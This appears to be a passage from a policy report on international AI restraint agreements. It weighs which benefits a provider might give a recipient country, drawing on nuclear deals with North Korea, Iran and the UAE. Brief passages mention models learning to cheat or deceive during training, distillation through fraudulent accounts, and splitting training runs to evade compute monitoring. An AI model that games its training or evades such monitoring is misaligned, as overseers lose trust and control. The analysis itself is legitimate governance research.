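The two researchers updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026. By then, DeepSeek had published seven major papers with 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. A country with universities like China's can evidently train most of its own frontier researchers, so a provider's courses would add less there than in a country without such universities.

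Foreign experience may matter more among the senior staff. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers (32%) had wholly Chinese careers. The 80 authors with any American affiliation were also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. This doesn't prove that American training made them better, because the most promising students are the most likely to win places abroad.

Among authors who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them returned to China. But these figures are a poor guide to how many foreign-trained researchers go home, because the study began with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in the United States and 800 stayed there, a study of a laboratory in China would find mostly the 200 who returned.

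Epoch AI believes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and suggests that pay is part of the reason. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for China's lower cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

A country can gain foreign expertise from a laboratory that a foreign company opens there, as well as from training abroad. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 four of its researchers published residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. One of them, Kaiming He, left for Facebook in the United States. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a Chinese image-recognition company, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded a Chinese self-driving company.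 A provider that sets up a laboratory in the recipient's country should expect local companies to hire many of the people it trains.

### When training drains talent

Training engineers abroad can reduce a recipient's capacity if too few of them return. Suppose 100 engineers who each contribute one unit of capacity at home go abroad for training that triples what each can contribute. The country gains only if more than a third of them return. If each returning engineer also teaches colleagues enough to add another two units, the threshold falls to a fifth. If 80% stay abroad, the country loses 40 units in the first case and breaks even in the second.

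A restraint agreement may encourage researchers to emigrate, since those who want to work on the most capable models will have to do it elsewhere. Yugoslavia lost many of its best nuclear scientists this way.

However, the provider can't assume that all emigrants will stay away. A government that decides to break out can offer its researchers abroad the frontier work that the agreement had ruled out, probably at much higher pay. If a few dozen experienced people returned, they might shorten breakout time considerably. Emigration therefore protects better against a slow build-up of skills than against a determined breakout.

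### What joint research passes on

Joint research can teach both skills and methods, but how much it teaches depends on the work. Testing a finished model usually requires only hosted access. The recipient's scientists learn what the model can do and where it fails, and perhaps that something they thought impossible has been done. Knowing this can be valuable, because a laboratory that knows a result is possible will put more effort into reproducing it.

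Evaluating how a company does its research reveals much more. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It reviewed staffing, training compute and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its access was restricted, but it saw much of the evidence that Anthropic later removed from the published report. The redactions kept this evidence from other developers, but if the evaluators had been a recipient's own scientists, they would already have seen it and taken what they learned home.

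Limiting joint work to safety only partly helps, because some research improves both safety and capability. In September Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one sample week went to safety. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) notes that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced both equally. Two governments would need a similar rule, and would probably find it harder to agree on one.

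Research on cheating is an example of this overlap. A model in training may find ways to get a high score without doing the task, and safety researchers worry that it will learn to deceive people. The Zyphra developer also lists this problem among the main obstacles to building stronger reasoning models. A method that prevents cheating would make a recipient's models both more honest and more capable.

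Shared tests raise a related problem because a developer can train on the same automatically graded tasks that measure a model's abilities. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) count purchased training tasks among the ways American work contributes to Chinese models. A provider can share a model's scores safely enough, but sharing the full set of tasks helps the recipient build its own capacity.

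Training a model together would pass on the most know-how. The recipient's engineers would work beside people who had done it before and practice the whole process, including the decisions that published papers leave out. The closest nuclear parallel is probably the Chinese technicians who stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant worked. Even if the joint model were small, much of what the engineers learned would apply to a larger one.

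### Model access as research labor

Dennis and colleagues distinguish access to AI systems from the resources used to develop them. This distinction weakens as models become able to do AI research.

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. KSL reported that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did not work fully autonomously in any part Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. A recipient with ample access to a hosted model could therefore gain a large research workforce without training anyone.

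METR more directly addressed how much AI speeds up research, which the share of work that AI leads doesn't show. According to Lorica's summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes research about 1.67 times as fast.

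In the simple breakout formula, a recipient with 60 units to gain and a yearly gain of 10 needs six years. With the same boost from AI, it would need 3.6 years. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the tests, so the breakout time would range from 5.6 years down to 2.9 years.

These times assume that the recipient keeps its access, but the provider can close the account when it discovers a breakout. The recipient would still keep the results of its earlier research. If it used the models for two years of permitted work and then broke out, it would have closed 33 of the 60 units and would need another 2.7 years to close the rest on its own. Without model access, it would have closed only 20 and would need another four years. Hosted access is a recurring benefit, but two years of it would permanently remove about 16 months of breakout time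 in this example.

A real recipient might gain less from AI agents than Anthropic does. Agents can propose many experiments, but running them takes chips, and experienced researchers still choose the questions and check the answers. Anthropic can also use models that it hasn't released. But a country with plenty of chips and few engineers might gain more, because the agents would do the work of the engineers it lacked.

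The gain also depends on what the recipient could use anyway. Any country can download open models, which Epoch AI finds have trailed the best closed models by a roughly constant margin. Hosted access to a frontier model adds only the difference between that model and the best one the recipient could download. That gap might be small for routine programming and large for research.

### Distillation

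A recipient can also use a strong model's answers to train its own, a method called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a laboratory pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it. The recipient keeps both the answers and the improved model.

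Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest known distillation efforts, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. A recipient with a generous official usage allowance could collect as much without fraud.

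Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. The table gives results Epoch AI compiled for R1 and smaller models trained on its outputs. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
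| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Student models may also do better on such tests than in general use. Allowing for this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs across a broad range of skills by a factor of several, but probably not ten. With a threefold reduction, 10,000 H100s would take about 96 days to match a training run of 10^26 operations, which would otherwise take them 289 days.

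People close to the industry disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. AsiaOne cites an American official as saying that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The Zyphra post goes further, arguing that losing access to American models would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories. According to the post, distilled examples mainly give a model a good start, and the large improvements come from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek had already shown that a model could learn to reason without distilled examples, though less efficiently.

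Both sides have motives for their positions. Washington wants support for restrictions, and Zyphra distills models itself. The technical argument against a dominant role for distillation seems fairly strong, and Epoch AI also thinks that developers need their own reinforcement learning. But Z.AI's delayed model suggests that blocking distillation slows a laboratory down somewhat. Most likely, distillation saves a capable developer a useful amount of time and money but can't replace the developer's own research.

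Distillation also tends to leave a developer dependent on someone else's breakthroughs, as the Shanghai researchers warned. This protects a provider that is still advancing, because a student model rarely overtakes its teacher. But if the provider's model has already passed a fixed limit, the recipient only has to catch up with the provider to exceed that limit too, and distillation is most useful for catching up.

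### Ranking the benefits

The table ranks the main benefits from most to least dangerous for a recipient that has some engineers and data centers but is well behind the frontier. The ranking is a judgment based mostly on what the recipient keeps after a cutoff, then on how much the benefit shortens breakout time. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for each entry.

| Benefit | What the recipient keeps | Breakout time removed | Evidence |
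|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model weights | Everything | Nearly all, if the limit is at or below that model's level | Strong, since a copy works as well as the original |
| Joint training of a large model | Skills, methods and perhaps the model | Large | Weak; mostly from nuclear cases |
| Chips the recipient owns | Chips, until they fail | Large if chips are what it lacks | Strong on quantity, moderate on time |
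| Hands-on engineering training | Skills, less those lost to emigration | Moderate to large, over several years | Moderate |
| Cloud credits | Trained models and experience | Large until the provider acts, small afterwards | Moderate to strong |
| Unrestricted hosted access to a frontier model | Research results and distilled models | Moderate, and rising | Moderate on speed at one company, weak elsewhere |
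| Joint safety research | Some methods, and any shared tasks | Small to moderate | Weak |
| Testing of finished models | Knowledge of what is possible | Small | Weak |
| Hosted applications for hospitals and schools | Experience of using them | Very small | Moderate |

The order depends on the recipient. For a country in China's position, which mainly lacks chips, owned chips and cloud credits would rank higher and training lower. For a country with a new data center and almost nobody to run it, hands-on training might matter more than another shipment of chips.

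Hosted access is the benefit whose classification is most likely to change. In March 2026, when Claude led about 1% of Anthropic's research, a provider could reasonably have treated access as ordinary consumption. Five months later the figure was 26%, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop research from accelerating further over the next year. If an agreement fixed its list of safe benefits at signing, the list could be out of date before the first annual review.

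## Benefits designed to leave less behind

Hosted applications for hospitals and schools rank as the safest benefit, but few governments would give up frontier AI for those alone. Nuclear suppliers had a similar problem and spent decades looking for benefits that a government would value highly but could not easily use to build a bomb.

### Reactors and oil for North Korea

In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction and a plant for separating plutonium. The small reactor could make about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to GAO, and the other two would have added about 200 kilograms a year, enough for some 50 bombs. Under the *Agreed Framework* of October 1994, North Korea froze these facilities and promised to dismantle them later. In return, an international consortium called the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)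 would build two light-water power reactors, and North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but their fuel usually stays inside longer, so other isotopes build up that make the plutonium more dangerous to handle and a bomb's yield harder to predict. Heavy fuel oil is useful mainly for heating, power stations and ships, and refiners can extract very little gasoline or diesel from it. It was also cheap. GAO's figures imply that it cost about $117 a ton, or $58 million a year, whereas KEDO expected the reactors to cost more than $4 billion, which North Korea would repay without interest.

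The freeze lasted eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, concluded that without it North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment program. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea announced in December that it would restart its frozen facilities, and in January that it was leaving the NPT. KEDO had only recently poured concrete for the first reactor, and it abandoned the project in 2006.

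North Korea broke out using what it already had, including the old reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which the CIA thought held enough plutonium for several weapons. Neither the oil nor the unfinished reactors seems to have helped. A benefit that leaves little behind doesn't shorten breakout time, but it doesn't lengthen it either. If an AI recipient already has large clusters and experienced engineers when it signs, such a benefit will not make it less able to break out.

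### Fuel instead of fuel-making plants

Suppliers have also offered to guarantee reactor fuel to countries that do without plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Other offers would let several countries own such a plant together. Ordinary power reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb, and the supplier can stop sending it.

Cleary (2012) argues in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that these ideas did not catch on because most countries could already buy fuel easily. An AI provider would have the same difficulty if it promised hosted access to a country that could download a model almost as good.

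The United States tried both approaches with Iran under the Shah. In 1975 it suggested that Iran reprocess spent fuel only in a multinational plant. Iranian officials saw this as a "device to impose international control" and rejected it, according to the American ambassador. Henry Kissinger, who supported the idea publicly as secretary of state, privately called it a fraud. He pointed out that the host could expel its foreign partner, and that the partner might not protest for fear of harming its other interests. The same could happen at a data center that a foreign company runs in the recipient's country.

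Washington next offered to supply fresh fuel and buy back the spent fuel, so that no plutonium would accumulate in Iran. Iran refused this too. In 1978 its negotiators accepted stricter terms that ruled out reprocessing American fuel in Iran, but neither government signed them before the revolution.

An unrelated benefit can also fail. In 1976 the United States offered Pakistan 100 A-7 fighter aircraft if it gave up a French reprocessing plant. Pakistan had lost a war to India in 1971 and had asked for an American security guarantee but not received one. It turned down the aircraft. Cleary finds that countries were most likely to give up fuel-making when they considered their relationship with Washington vital and believed it was at risk, as South Korea did.

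The United States later wrote the restriction into some of its nuclear cooperation agreements. Under the "gold standard" version, a partner gives up enrichment and reprocessing in exchange for access to American nuclear technology. The United Arab Emirates agreed to this in 2009 and accepted more intrusive inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. It built the Barakah nuclear power plant with South Korean help and did not seek enrichment, PBS reports. Taiwan also accepted the restriction, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted it.

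Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, proposed that the United States buy out such capabilities with large packages of political, economic and military help. Refusing to supply the technology was becoming less effective because France, Russia and eventually China could supply it, and punishing allies also hurt the United States. Volpe argued that a buyout would work only at the earliest stage, before a country had built anything expensive to give up. It was therefore unlikely to succeed with Japan or South Korea but had some promise for Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Volpe also warned of moral hazard, because rewarding one country for giving up enrichment gives others a reason to show interest in it.

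By contrast, a US-Saudi agreement that went to Congress in August 2026 would allow enrichment to just under 20% at a facility on Saudi soil, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* notes that it also does not require the more intrusive inspections that the UAE accepted. On December 3, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would come into force later that month.

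This makes the UAE's early acceptance look less attractive, since a neighbor that held out got better terms. An AI provider that gives late signers more generous benefits would encourage other countries to wait. The case doesn't show that an early buyout would have failed, however, because it is unclear whether Washington ever offered a package as large as Volpe had in mind.

### AI benefits that are harder to convert

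The main AI designs follow the nuclear ones fairly closely. A provider can keep the dangerous equipment, limit what the recipient does with it, or supply only a finished product.

| Design | How it limits breakout | Nearest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute hosted abroad | The provider can shut it off | Fuel supplied from abroad | The recipient keeps the models it trains |
| Limits on training runs | The recipient can run models and train small ones only | Research reactor fuel enriched to only 20% | The recipient may add small runs together |
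| Monitored model access | The company keeps the weights and can see how the recipient uses the model | Metered fuel oil | Permitted research may help a breakout |
| Finished applications | They do one job and teach little about AI | Subsidized vaccines | They offer little to a state that wants its own AI industry |
| Cash or equity | No technology changes hands | Foreign aid | Cash can buy chips, and donors often pay less than they promised |

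Compute hosted abroad is safer if the provider also restricts the software. Dennis and colleagues distinguish cloud services that let customers use the hardware directly from those that offer prepared tools for building applications. Direct use is better suited to training a new model. A provider that offered only prepared tools could let a ministry adapt and run approved models without giving it a general-purpose cluster.

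A limit on training runs has to count all the compute that went into a model. If the limit is 10^25 operations per run, a recipient could reach 10^26 by carrying out ten runs, each starting from the model the last one produced. The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, after three years a run at the original limit would produce a model as capable as one that needed eight times as much compute at the start.

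A provider of monitored access could offer a model that is a generation or two old, restrict how fast it runs, and limit how far customers can modify it. Each restriction makes the model less useful for AI research but also makes the offer less attractive.

Finished applications are safest when they do a narrow job. A hospital learns almost nothing about training a frontier model from using a system that reads chest scans. Science tools require more care, because an agent that writes research software for biologists may also be able to write training code. Applications also need infrastructure to be useful, and about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access.

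Most recipients would prefer cash to in-kind help of the same value, but the hard part is getting donors to pay. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns and promised the rest to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

Dennis and colleagues also describe a fund that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay out the dividends internationally. A recipient's income would then rise with the profits of the industry it had agreed to stay out of. Shares could also avoid part of the problem Stafford and Trager found with cash, because a fund that already owns them does not depend on the leader's willingness to keep paying. But if the recipient could keep the shares after breaking out, they would give it no reason to keep to the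 agreement. An independent trustee would have to hold them and stop that recipient's dividends if it broke the agreement.

### Telling permitted use from forbidden use

Even fuel oil was difficult to monitor. KEDO put flow meters in the seven North Korean plants that were allowed to burn it. GAO testified in 1999 that the meters had failed repeatedly, which KEDO blamed on the plants' unstable electricity. Early that year, the meters were out for over three months at the Sonbong plant, which had used more than half of the oil, and North Korea reported unusually high consumption there during the outage. Nobody monitored the oil in storage or on its way to the plants. American officials thought North Korea had used perhaps 5% of the oil for unauthorized purposes.

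The leak did not matter much because the oil was of little use for anything dangerous. A similar leak of compute could be serious. If a recipient had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, a 5% leak would be 10,000 of them, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about 289 days.

A cloud provider can count the chips a customer uses and for how long. It can also try to classify the work without reading it. Ordinary large-scale training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while running a model for a hospital involves many short, separate jobs. The difference is less clear for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it would in normal use. A customer trying to hide a training run could also split it among several accounts.

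A company that hosts its model can inspect requests and block obvious attempts to copy the model. But many requests are ambiguous, since code that speeds up a weather model may also speed up AI training. Detection can also come late, as Anthropic's account of the distillation of Claude suggests.

Chips in the recipient's own buildings are the hardest to monitor. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. If a recipient secretly used a fifth of the chips it had declared idle, ten challenges would have an 89% chance of reaching at least one of the chips in use. But the test shows only that a chip is busy, so it is of little use in a civilian data center, where most chips should be busy anyway.

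Future chips could contain hardware that blocks or reports large training runs, which would make it less risky to let a recipient own them. Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that substantial research was still needed to show whether this was feasible. For now, a provider can probably limit the total compute it rents to a recipient, but would find it much harder to tell what the recipient does with it.

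### The case for self-determination

The safeguards described above are a problem for many governments because they limit technological self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues define as a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. A country might want its own engineers and data centers so that it can build models in its own languages, keep its health records at home, or decide for itself what an AI system may tell its citizens. A hosted service that a foreign company can monitor and switch off provides none of this.

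Dependence also gives the provider power over matters unrelated to AI. Dennis and colleagues expect that leading AI states may use their control to win political concessions, as states with oil or control of financial infrastructure do now. If a country has reorganized its hospitals and tax offices around a hosted model, the threat of losing it could influence a vote at the United Nations or a trade dispute. If the provider withdrew, the country would be worse off than if it had never relied on the service.

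Recipients can also object that the terms are unequal. Saudi Arabia argues that enrichment-free agreements treat NPT members differently, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*. A restraint agreement would be even more unequal if the provider kept building the technology the recipient had given up.

The record supports some of these fears. The United States made the Agreed Framework non-binding because it wanted flexibility to respond to North Korea's actions. KEDO then ran short of money and delivered oil late. At a US Senate hearing in the late 1990s, the chair said that KEDO was $47 million in debt and that North Korea had begun maintenance work on its closed plutonium plant because of the delays (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 105-652*). Because deliveries were irregular, North Korea also stockpiled oil, which made the agreement harder to verify. By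 June 1999 it had about 110,000 tons, nearly three months' supply, in tanks and pits that nobody monitored.

The objection is difficult to answer because the fear of losing the benefits is also what holds a recipient to its promise, and a recipient unharmed by their withdrawal would have nothing to lose by breaking out. A provider can try to withdraw the benefits only if the recipient breaks its promise, so that a recipient that keeps its promise can count on receiving them.

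### Staged transfers, guarantors and reserves

One reply is to hand over lasting benefits in stages as trust grows. Under the Agreed Framework, for example, North Korea had to accept full inspections before KEDO delivered the key nuclear components of the first reactor, and it had to dismantle its old facilities before the second was complete. Staging protected the provider well, because North Korea had only the reactor foundations when the project ended. It protected the recipient less well, because the first reactor, due in 2003, was unlikely to run before 2008. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a five-year delay makes a benefit worth 41% less.

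For AI, a provider could start with hosted services, then finance local data centers, and later supply chips with built-in limits. This would give recipients a path toward more independence. It would also postpone the danger of breakout, since each stage leaves the recipient with more capacity than the last. Staging makes most sense if moving to the next stage depends on better verification rather than the passage of time.

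Several providers could also guarantee the benefits together. If each of three had a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all three withdrew would be 0.1%. If two always followed the first, it would be 10%. KEDO eventually had 12 member states and the European Union, but this did not prevent late deliveries, and its board stopped the oil on behalf of all members at once. AI guarantors might be no more independent, because most of them would rely on American chips and the US government could restrict how those chips are used.

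Truly independent guarantors create the opposite problem. France's fuel for Tarapur protected India, but it also weakened American pressure for inspections. Guarantors would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and who decides, and that decision would have to come before the recipient could finish a training run.

A reserve held by a third party seems more promising. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal included an international body that would hold nuclear material contributed by several states. In an AI agreement, a neutral institution could hold money for several years of hosted services, or keep a copy of an approved model and enough chips to run it. If the provider withdrew without cause, the institution would keep the service running while the recipient looked for another supplier, but it would end the service if the recipient broke out.

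Money is easier to hold in reserve than a model, which becomes outdated, attracts thieves and needs a host that the provider cannot pressure. But the money might buy nothing if every company able to supply a comparable model obeyed the government that had withdrawn. A reserve would therefore work best for ordinary public services that an older model can provide. It would also give the recipient less reason to stockpile secretly, as North Korea did with oil.

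### How large a retained share can be

A package could consist mostly of recurring benefits, with a small retained share that would give the recipient some independence. The earlier example, with thresholds of 100 and 145, can show how small that share has to be. As before, breakout value is 60 at signing and the discount factor is 0.9. All the numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose the provider spends 12 a period and the retained share is s. The recurring part is worth what it costs, and the recipient loses it by breaking out. The retained part adds its cost to breakout value, but a tenth of the accumulated addition disappears each period as chips fail and skills go out of date. Staying is then worth 120(1 − s). The retained stock levels off when each period's addition, 12s, equals the tenth that disappears, which happens at 120s. The package is safe in the long run if

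60 + 120s ≤ 120(1 − s)

s ≤ 0.25

| Retained share | Recurring benefit per period | Value of staying | Long-run breakout value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 120 | 60 | Safe |
| 10% | 10.8 | 108 | 72 | Safe, with a margin of 36 |
| 25% | 9 | 90 | 90 | Just safe |
| 40% | 7.2 | 72 | 108 | Stopping is unsafe from period 3; breakout in period 9 |

Moving one unit a period from recurring to retained benefits reduces the margin by 20, because staying becomes worth 10 less and breaking out eventually becomes worth 10 more. Setting the cap also requires a good estimate of breakout value. If that value were really 72 at signing, the highest safe share would be 20%, and if it were 84, 15%.

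If the retained benefits do not wear out, the cap should apply to their total stock, such as the number of working chips in the country and the number of people who have run large training jobs. A cap on yearly spending is not enough because the benefits would still accumulate. With a retained share of 10% and no loss of value, breakout value would rise by 1.2 a period and pass the value of staying after period 40. Trained engineers who teach others could make this happen sooner. A provider could replace chips that fail without adding to the total.

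The provider may also be tempted to pay less than it promised. With a 10% share, staying is worth 108 and breakout at most 72, so the provider could cut the recurring benefit from 10.8 to 7.2 without causing a breakout. It would save 3.6 a period, worth 36 in total. To make such a cut unprofitable, a reserve that went to the recipient after the cut would have to hold at least 36, or about three and a third periods of promised payments.

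The recipient's own capacity to break out provides the rest of its protection. This fits Stafford and Trager's argument that a provider keeps its promises to a recipient that could still race. If breakout value fell to 30, the provider could cut the payment to 3 unless the reserve held 78. The weaker a recipient will become under the agreement, the larger the reserve it should ask for at the start.
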